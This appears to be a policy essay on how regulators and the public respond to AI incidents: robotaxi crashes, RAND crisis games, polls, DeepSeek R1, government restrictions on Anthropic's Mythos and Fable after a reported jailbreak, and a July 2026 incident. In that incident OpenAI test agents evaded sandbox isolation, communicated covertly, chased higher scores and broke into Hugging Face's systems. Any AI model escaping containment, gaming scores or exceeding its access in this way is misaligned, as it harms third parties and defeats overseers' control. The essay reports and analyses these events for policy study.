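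The federal government may adopt its first standard for how self-driving cars behave. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes NHTSA's plan to define the driving skills that an autonomous vehicle must have, with tests to measure them. The agency planned to start by asking for public comment, and wants to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, more than a decade after Herzberg's death. In June, however, the agency had also proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless cars.

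These two proposals do not cancel each other out, because a brake pedal is useless in a car that no person can drive, whereas a driving test would address the failures that occurred. But the pedal rule was already a formal proposal in July, when the driving test was still only a plan.

### Permits mattered more than the size of the harm

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver was reportedly using a driver-assistance system. NHTSA opened a special investigation, one of nearly 50 into such Tesla crashes since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). California banned Waymo's cars from freeways within six days, even though they had hurt nobody on Highway 101.

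The main reason for this difference is probably legal. A car with driver assistance still has a human driver and needs no self-driving permit, so officials had no permit to suspend. The human driver may also share the blame, which makes a quick decision against the manufacturer harder to justify. A driverless car has no such driver, and in California its maker needs the DMV's permission for as long as the car operates.

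Suspending one company's permit is also politically easier than writing a rule for every company. Officials can point to a specific failure, the company's competitors have no reason to object, and passengers can take another taxi. A general rule takes years and gives the whole industry a reason to resist. Officials acted against Uber within eight days of its accident and against Cruise within 22 days, but most of the requirements for their competitors did not change.

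The industry often argues that delay leads to more deaths, but this argument has had little effect on these decisions. When a driverless car killed a well-known San Francisco cat in 2025, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that "many pets will be saved by autonomy." Waymo claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that held on freeways, the ban could cause injuries by putting passengers back in cars with human drivers. But Waymo had offered public freeway rides for only a year, interrupted by a long pause, so most of its record probably comes from slower roads. Nobody could identify a specific person whom a Waymo would have saved, either.

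These accidents are weak evidence about a large AI crisis. The Uber accident killed one person and the Cruise accident seriously injured another, and nobody needed the cars to respond to an emergency. The DMV could keep Waymo off freeways without stopping most of the company's business. Withdrawing a frontier model that hospitals and companies rely on would disrupt far more people.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

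China also tightened its control of robotaxis in 2026, although American officials had cited the race with China as a reason to ease requirements. On the evening of March 31, about 80 to 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped on main roads in Wuhan. They had lost contact with Baidu's servers, and their software was designed to stop the car if that happened. According to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report, other cars rear-ended some of them, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours while the emergency button failed to bring help. Police said nobody was injured.

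Baidu halted its service in Wuhan the next day. The authorities then froze robotaxi authorisations, and San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reports that they resumed granting them in July, after several months. Momenta, a competitor of Baidu, was one of the first to benefit, with a licence to test in Shenzhen, according to Tessier (2026), in *Robotaxis en Chine*. The freeze therefore affected companies that had nothing to do with the failure, unlike the suspensions in Arizona and California.

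In June, Chinese officials also completed the draft of a mandatory national standard for self-driving systems. It requires a car to handle a lost connection safely without relying on remote staff. Standards of this kind usually take years to write, so the work had probably begun before the stoppage. Even so, China was closer than the United States to a national requirement for how the software behaves. By August 3, Baidu's cars were back in three districts of Wuhan.

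## Simulated AI crises and opinion surveys

Tabletop exercises are one way to study how governments might respond to an AI crisis much larger than a robotaxi accident. Players take the roles of officials or companies and decide how to respond to an invented crisis. Opinion surveys show what the public might want. Pollsters questioned Americans about AI before and after July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into another company's systems.

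### Games about an AI race

In Intelligence Rising, an early simulation game, players act for countries such as the United States and China and for AI companies competing to build more capable systems. Facilitators who had run 43 games over four years saw players repeatedly make international agreements and then have trouble keeping them. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game dramatically. The facilitators described recurring patterns but did not count how often players slowed down, paused or sped up.

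The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, runs its own games. One player has described two of them. In the first, the American government was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the organisers expect it to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the unusually worried and competent one, and everyone else behaved roughly as expected. China had much less leverage than the United States, and the AIs won easily.

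The organisers decided before each game which government would want a pause, so the games can't show whether a real government would want one. They do suggest that a pause depends more on Washington than on Beijing. The organisers also have their own view about whether a pause is right, having proposed delaying superintelligent AI until 2040 (Axios, *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026). Accounts of single games can't show how often players choose to pause.

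### A cyberattack by rogue AI

RAND, an American research organisation, has published more detail about its "Day After" exercises. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, and its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of games in the hundreds. In each two-hour game, 10 to 16 players act as the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players discuss options prepared by their imaginary staffs and recommend what the president should do. Halfway through, the crisis changes, usually for the worse.

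One scenario comes close to an accident crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four games played over two months from spring 2025. According to its participant table, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. The players first learned that a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were taking over factories.

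Players' preferred response depended mainly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to block Chinese moves elsewhere, for example against Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If they blamed an AI acting alone, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down computer networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first days could have ruled out the best response later.

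In all four games, players wanted to shut down systems the AI might have infected but doubted that the government could. Many of the machines belonged to private companies, and some came from abroad. Players also worried about the economic side effects of emergency measures. The possibility of further attacks made them more willing to accept disruption.

At least some players in every game also wanted to make sure that AI development for cyberdefence could continue, even when everyone knew that AI had caused the harm. They expected to need AI to stop future attacks by AI.

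Smith and colleagues do not report how many players wanted to slow AI development or speed it up. None of the plans and capabilities they list would require a model to pass a test before release. The closest is a government capability to analyse AI models quickly, which players wanted in order to trace an attack and fight back. The scenario may explain the omission, since a release test would not help against an AI that has already escaped. But the organisers had also asked how to prevent future attacks, and a release test would have been a natural answer.

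### A rival's advance and an engineered virus

A second RAND scenario is closer to an outside emergency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six games about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Players learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had already reached AGI and asked the government for support.

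Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation. They also suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to hold China back or speed up American companies. Others were more worried about the danger to humanity and would have given up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

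The published takeaways do not give the size of either group. They suggest that news of a rival doesn't make everyone rush, since it led some players to recommend an agreement. The most common proposals would not have changed release requirements. Looser energy rules would help companies train models sooner, but each model could still face the same tests.

The third scenario resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a bioweapon made with AI. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten games with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the story, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, and several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players had to weigh restricting AI models against going after the people who might misuse them. The capability they most wanted was better outbreak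 monitoring. ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the report (2026) adds that containing advanced AI looked infeasible and that players prioritized resilience, including more vaccines and treatments.

If officials in a real pandemic concluded that they could no longer contain the technology, they would have less reason to tighten tests on the next model. But in a simulation, that conclusion depends on details the organisers chose, such as how many groups already have the technology.

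Girven describes the aim of RAND's games as "not prediction but preparedness," and the games are better suited to preparedness. Nobody will investigate a player who makes the wrong choice, and no company loses money if a player recommends a shutdown, so the games mostly remove the fear of blame that influences real regulators. A two-hour game also can't show whether a new requirement would last. The games are more useful for finding options that officials lack, such as a way to shut down dangerous machines, because a missing option is a problem whatever the players' motives.

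### Whether opinion changed after July 2026

Polls from before and after July are hard to compare because pollsters word their questions differently. But Quinnipiac University has asked the same question several times: whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. According to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), 55% of Americans answered "more harm" in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. In September the figure was 53%, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) called "little changed."

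The share of Americans who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI had also risen before the break-ins, from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

The question about harm is an imperfect guide to support for testing. Someone who expects AI to take jobs or spoil education might have answered "more harm" in March and again after a break-in, even if the break-in made them want stricter tests. There is also some evidence of a change. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey from September 18–21, found opinion less settled than Quinnipiac did, as its title indicates. Even a clear rise in concern would be hard to attribute to the break-ins alone, because by the autumn leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

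The apparent trend in opinion about the pace of AI depends on which pollsters are compared. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of adults held that view in February 2026. YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71% in May. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) gives 64% for an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on September 24–28. But Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reports a September poll of voters in which only half thought AI was moving too fast.

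Part of the difference comes from the answer options. Pew's results include 16% who were not sure. Excluding them raises Pew's 63% to 75%, which would make concern appear to have fallen by 11 points between February and the AP-NORC poll, rather than barely changed. Neither comparison is good evidence about the effect of the July break-ins.

### How the question changes the answer

Support for safety requirements is high in nearly every poll. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development," and 9% opposed it. In June, before the break-ins, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative it offered. The institute favours regulation, but Quinnipiac's result suggests that the institute's wording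 alone doesn't explain its finding.

Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on how pollsters ask. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until companies had proved that AI was safe. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported in September 2026 that more than two-thirds of voters agreed with a proposal in Congress to pause advanced AI until rules were in place and to ban superintelligence. But when Quinnipiac offered four choices that month, only 30% wanted companies to stop until the safety of powerful systems could be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

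Many people who support a pause when a poll offers no milder option seem to prefer a slowdown. The difference may matter little for release requirements, since a required test would slow companies down without stopping them.

A pollster can also mention dangers before asking about tests. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey* (2025) asked 2,000 adults whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. In the published list, that question comes directly after one about people using AI to develop biological or nuclear weapons. In a June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute (2026) described pre-release government tests as checks on whether AI could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Those are real purposes of such tests, but people who have just read about them may support the tests more than people who have to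 think of a reason themselves.

Voters may still favour caution when a poll mentions a rival country. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. However, voters weren't responding to news that China had just overtaken the United States, so the poll is weak evidence of how they would react in an emergency.

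### Why popular rules may not pass

Polls measure agreement, but politicians also need to know how strongly people feel and whether they will vote on the issue. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. President Trump nevertheless opposed slowing down, citing China as the reason. Only 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI, but 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on it. Voters who want stricter rules and trust neither party have no obvious way to reward a politician for supporting such rules.

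People may also agree on the danger and disagree about the remedy. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. The first group might prefer to punish criminals or restrict access to a model, while the second has more reason to want tests of its behavior.

Experts can be much more sceptical of strict rules than the public. In RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, participants assessed 11 kinds of policy for reducing the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe. They considered mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards among the least promising, and preferred voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. By the end, they were also more doubtful that most of the policies were feasible. The exercise was about AI developers' incentives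 in general, and a serious accident could make a mandatory test more feasible than the participants expected.

### An experiment that varies the crisis

None of these polls randomly assigned people different crises to react to, so they can't show whether the kind of crisis changes what people want. The AI Policy Institute instead varied the alternatives to mandatory standards, and the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han varied the size of the risk.

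An experiment could test whether the kind of crisis matters by having people read an invented news story and then answer questions about a new AI model. Each person would get a randomly chosen story describing no attack, an attack by an AI acting on its own, or an attack by criminals using AI. Both attacks would kill the same number of people. Half of each group would also read that a Chinese company was about to overtake its American competitors. This makes six groups, including one that reads about both an attack by an AI acting on its own and the Chinese company's advance.

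Everyone would then say how many weeks the new model should be tested before release and who should be able to block the release. They would answer again after learning that the model could help stop further attacks, which would make the downside of waiting clear. Asking the same people again three months later would show whether their answers lasted.

Such an experiment would need about 2,350 people, or 390 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between any two groups in support for a rule that about half of people favoured. That is close to the size of the AP-NORC poll. Finding out whether news of a rival reduced the effect of an accident by ten points would take about twice as many people. Repeating the experiment with congressional staff and agency officials would help show whether the people who write the rules react as the public does.

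RAND could vary its games in the same way by telling half of the groups that China had launched the cyberattack and the other half that an AI had acted alone. It already plans to try modified versions of the scenario. But players in a game influence one another, so each game would count as a single result. Even with 52 games, divided equally, RAND could reliably detect only a difference of nearly 40 percentage points or more in how often the groups recommended stricter tests.

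## Two alarms about what AI can do: DeepSeek in 2025 and Claude Mythos in 2026

In RAND's games, news that China was racing towards a breakthrough led some players to hurry and others to seek an agreement. Real officials have faced two surprises about what AI can do. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it had almost caught up with its American rivals. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company would not offer it to the public. Neither model had caused a disaster, so governments were reacting to what the models could do.

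### DeepSeek's R1 and the revoked order

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou funded by a hedge fund, released its model R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 did about as well on mathematics and coding tests as OpenAI's o1, then one of the best American models, and anyone could download it for free. DeepSeek said the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier research. On January 27, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors began to doubt that AI companies needed so many expensive chips. President Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries."

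The largest loosening of US requirements that month had another cause. In October 2023, President Biden had signed an order requiring developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share their safety test results. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, the day DeepSeek released R1 and a week before the market fell. He had promised during the campaign to repeal it, as the Center for American Progress notes. On January 23, still before the market fell, he told officials to find and undo whatever remained of Biden's policy.

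### The competition argument after R1

R1 strengthened the argument, already used by opponents of regulation, that any rule slowing American companies would help China. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license powerful models. When a senator asked him in May 2025 about requiring government approval before release, he said it would be "disastrous."

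US law changed little, mainly because there was little left to loosen. The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that observers expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI. But it kept testing models, including DeepSeek's. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, subtitled "Winning the Race", assigned CAISI to check frontier models for national security risks. Rivalry with China gave the government a reason to keep a testing office, since officials wanted to know how good the Chinese models were.

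Companies could relax their own requirements more easily. On the day Nvidia's shares fell, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases." In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine a new model, when it had once given them months. OpenAI replied that its tests had become more efficient. The same month, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the overall risk would not rise much, and to announce any such change. These events fit the models of racing teams, but OpenAI was also competing with Google, Anthropic and Meta, so R1 was at most one of several causes.

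The clearest postponement came in the European Union. The AI Act requires companies to show that high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, meet safety requirements before selling them. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. In July 2025 a spokesman for the European Commission ruled out any pause, but in November the Commission proposed one. The EU has since delayed most of the duties until December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as toys until August 2028.

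The Commission's stated reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Worries about competitiveness also played a part, but they predated R1. Mario Draghi's report on the European economy criticized the burden of EU technology rules four months before R1 came out. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, the category that includes R1 and its American competitors, took effect on schedule in August 2025.

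Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app within ten days of R1's release, and several governments banned the app from official devices. A rival's advance can therefore lead a government to ease requirements for its own companies while tightening them for the rival.

### A model its maker would not sell

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, reports that the model could independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. This ability could help software maintainers fix the flaws or help criminals break in. Anthropic did not make the model generally available. It offered the model, for defensive work only, to a limited set of organisations that maintain important software, under Project Glasswing.

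According to a footnote in the document, Anthropic's decision to hold the model back did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it assesses the most severe risks, and the company still considered catastrophic risks low. It tightened its requirements because of what it found in testing. But because the decision was voluntary, Anthropic was also free to reverse it, and by early June it was selling a successor with safeguards against misuse.

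Before opening the model widely to its own staff on February 24, Anthropic also spent 24 hours checking whether an early version might damage the company's systems. It had never run such a check before. The fictional OpenBrain had no obligation to check a model this way before using it internally.

The White House soon became involved in deciding who could use Mythos. It reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, but officials scrutinised the expansion of access to it less closely.

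### An order shelved and then signed

On May 5 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the office had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed to let testers see what the models could do.

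Six days later, Courtney Rozen of Reuters found that the Commerce Department had taken the announcement off its website. The voluntary tests continued. The department was competing with the intelligence agencies for control of AI testing, which may explain the removal.

The White House was also preparing an executive order that would have let companies submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Executives were travelling to Washington for the May 21 signing when Trump called it off. He had just spoken to Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, his AI adviser until March.

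Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead." But a source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation." If so, China was partly a respectable excuse for a dislike he already had. Sacks reportedly also worried that companies would come to need the government's approval in practice and that a later president could make the tests compulsory. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, considered this objection more revealing than the one about China.

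Other Trump supporters wanted a stricter order. More than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter that week urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 87% of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such powers, but the result fits the other polls.

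Trump signed the order on June 2, twelve days after shelving it. PBS reported that there was no ceremony. The main change was a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. Sacks dropped his opposition after that change, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

Executive Order 14409 has the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, decide which models the order covers. The NSA bases its decision on a classified test of hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model that was dangerous only because it could help make biological weapons. The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence.

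The cut to 30 days may shorten the wait less than it appears. The 30 days end when a company gives the model to "other trusted partners", whom it chooses together with the government. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on how long a model can stay with those partners before the public gets it. The order also doesn't specify what happens if the tests are unfinished after 30 days or the company and the government disagree about the results.

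### Anthropic's models go offline

Ten days after the signing, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was the version for the general public and had safeguards against hacking. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone.

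The letter gave no details of the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that officials had apparently learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. As far as the company could tell, the jailbreak was to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that GPT-5.5 and other models could find them without a jailbreak. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and the testers together had spent thousands of hours on the work.

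Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its broader argument was harder to dismiss. It suspects that no company can currently build a model that resists every jailbreak, so treating one narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would stop nearly all new releases. But the company also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law with a clear and fair procedure.

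An official told Axios, as quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. By this account, the danger was temporary. The June 2 order had given several agencies 30 days to start improving the security of federal systems, and that deadline fell the day after the models came back.

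Mythos 5 partly returned on June 26, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a June 30 letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. Anthropic restored access the next day, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Fable came back with an extra filter, which CAISI had tested. CyberScoop reported that the filter was expected to block the techniques in question 99.9% of the time, but also to flag harmless coding requests more often. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the terms of the return included federal testing of Anthropic's future models before release. The ban lasted 18 days, but the filter and the testing commitment could last much longer.

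### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

The next case involved OpenAI, which had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on June 26 until the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked for a limited preview instead. OpenAI told the government which partners took part. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from many people who need them, including those who defend computer networks.

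OpenAI did not think GPT-5.6 was dangerous enough to withhold. In the company's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the strongest version of the model found flaws and some pieces of an attack but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that tests can't cover every way people might combine a model with other tools.

OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). This was 13 days later than it had planned.

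The Center for American Progress criticises officials for declining to publish the voluntary framework, which they reportedly finished in August. Officials have good reason to hide the exact test questions, since a company could otherwise train its model to pass, but that doesn't explain why the public can't know how long a review may take or who can extend it. Without the framework, outsiders also can't judge whether requirements have tightened or loosened since the July break-ins.

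### Real alarm or a quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic and the Pentagon had been in a dispute since February over contract terms that limited the use of Anthropic's models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop the terms, the Defense Department designated the company a "supply chain risk". According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge found the designation to be an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. Allies of the administration have denied that the dispute led to the June order. Transformer wrote that it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

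Some evidence suggests that the quarrel influenced the government's actions. The government had watched Mythos more closely than GPT-5.5, although the two models were nearly equal in capability. It acted against Fable based on a report from Amazon, without a completed test or a published threshold. Anthropic says other models could do everything the jailbreak revealed.

The treatment of OpenAI is the best evidence that officials were really alarmed. OpenAI had no such feud with the administration and had signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, yet two weeks later it also had to hold back a model. Officials had also been preparing an order on hacking risks for weeks before June. But they might have restrained OpenAI even if they had acted against Anthropic out of spite, because letting OpenAI freely release a comparable model after shutting down Anthropic's would have looked like favouritism.

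OpenAI got gentler treatment, with a request instead of an order and a limited launch instead of a shutdown. Officials' dislike of Anthropic could explain the difference, but so could the companies' responses, since Anthropic had reportedly refused to pause and OpenAI agreed to. Alarm probably explains why the government acted, while its quarrel with Anthropic may have made it quicker to give an order rather than make a request. If both played a part, the June order is a poor guide to what officials would do about an equally capable model from a company they liked.

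### Licensing without a law

The administration's critics include both people who want AI regulation and people who don't. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the system an involuntary licensing regime in which "nobody knows what the requirements are," not even the administration. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "almost vibes-based" in remarks reported by PYMNTS. Transformer, which thinks dangerous models probably need government oversight, called it the worst version of a licensing regime because officials acted after the launch and without agreed rules. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the result as a "shadow AI policy."

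These critics have the stronger argument about procedure, because a company can't design a model to pass a test that nobody has described. The drug laws gave companies a standard to meet and the FDA a deadline, and the FAA had to explain the grounding of the 737 MAX. In June 2026, however, Anthropic learned of the government's concern only in outline, after its product had reached hundreds of millions of people.

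Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress also fears political abuse. In his hypothetical examples, an administration could let one party use a new model before an election and make the other wait, or favour a company in which the president's family had invested. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure requirements and judicial review.

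Just Security sees the opposite danger, that the largest companies will like the arrangement. They help design the framework and choose the trusted partners, so they could use it to keep out smaller competitors. OpenAI's complaint in June suggests that at least one large company disliked being restrained, but OpenAI also said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process" for later releases.

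The agencies may not be able to do the work well, either. The Brennan Center notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of three agencies that had to design the tests, had lost a third of its staff under Trump. An agency that tests poorly might miss dangerous models or delay safe ones because it is unsure about them.

### Whether the restrictions help China

RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation. It also made the stronger claim that they could give Chinese companies a victory in developing and selling competing models abroad.

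Delaying a model's sale by 13 or 18 days does not stop its maker from using it internally or training the next one, though the company loses some revenue and user feedback. Repeated delays could add up, and an order that covers foreign employees can slow research directly. Still, two or three weeks would be a small part of a lead measured in months.

Foreign customers have a better reason to worry. On June 12 a bank or hospital outside the United States that relied on Fable lost access to it within an evening because of a letter it could not read and had no right to appeal. A Chinese model that the customer has downloaded to its own computers can't be withdrawn that way. This could push some buyers towards Chinese models even if those are less capable. But RANE's warning came three days after OpenAI's limited launch, too early for anyone to measure such a shift. A published procedure with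 advance notice would reduce this problem while keeping the tests.

### Why the two alarms had different effects

| Question | DeepSeek's R1 (2025) | Claude Mythos (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of harm or remedy? | American AI looked like the remedy for China's advance | Both, since attackers and defenders could use it |
| How visible was the cost of waiting? | Fairly visible, as a shrinking lead and falling share prices | Low for the public, higher for customers and network defenders |
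| A rival who would not wait? | Yes, and its progress was the alarm | Yes, but officials believed the United States was ahead |
| Power to stop a release? | No dedicated federal power, and few wanted one | Export controls, plus pressure on companies |
| Proposal at hand? | Deregulation, which Trump had already promised | Testing by CAISI and a draft order |

China was the rival in both cases. In May 2026 the argument about China delayed the order by twelve days and helped cut the review period by two-thirds, but did not prevent it. A month later the government stopped two leading American models anyway. Officials could see that Mythos threatened computer networks they were responsible for, including their own, whereas R1 had mainly threatened American companies' market position.

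The tightening in 2026 was also faster than most of the changes that followed accidents. Anthropic restricted Mythos before any disaster, and the government restricted Fable within hours of deciding to. But Anthropic's decision rested on its own judgment, and the government's on a power meant for exports. Either restriction could end as quickly as it began, whereas the 1962 drug law, which took longer, is still in force.

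## The AI agent break-ins of July 2026 and the response

In July 2026, during an internal test, some of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models. The earlier alarms over DeepSeek's R1 and Claude Mythos concerned what AI models might do, but this incident caused real damage. Nobody was hurt, but it is the closest frontier AI has come to an accident crisis, because the models were clearly the cause and OpenAI admitted it.

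### Agents that got out of a test

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack computer systems, and had given them fewer safeguards than the models it sells. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were supposed to have no internet access and that agents working on different tasks were supposed to be isolated from each other. The agents got around both restrictions. When stuck on a task, they searched other companies' systems for anything that might raise their scores. The independent evaluator METR counted about 1,200 agents that had communicated without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and took over part of OpenAI's own research network.

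Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and on July 21 the company announced that its models were responsible. DW quoted Sam Altman as calling it "a significant security incident". OpenAI could have found out much sooner, because one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise how much the agents were communicating. People had also seen warning signs before the Three Mile Island accident without passing them on.

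Other companies soon reported similar incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation during tests. Meta disclosed in August that a model had reached beyond its test environment. Officials could call the first 737 MAX crash a one-off, but nobody could plausibly say that about the break-ins by September 2026, because three leading companies had disclosed similar incidents.

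A rule that every model must pass a test before going on sale would not have stopped the break-ins. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and it did the damage during a test. A rule about how companies run their tests, or about what a model must pass before they use it internally, might have stopped them.

### What the companies changed

In August, OpenAI paused some of its training over safety concerns for the first time. The break-ins were one of two reasons it gave for its stricter safeguards, though Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The other reason was that OpenAI had found that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its safety policy, which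 committed it to pausing development until it had better protections. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had played no part in the break-ins.

The policy explains why OpenAI had to stop, but the break-ins probably made it more thorough about what it fixed before starting again. OpenAI listed training delays among its responses to the incident, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26, after the two-week pause had ended. A company with no such policy would have had to decide under pressure both whether to stop and what to fix. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but according to Axios it withdrew that commitment in February 2026.

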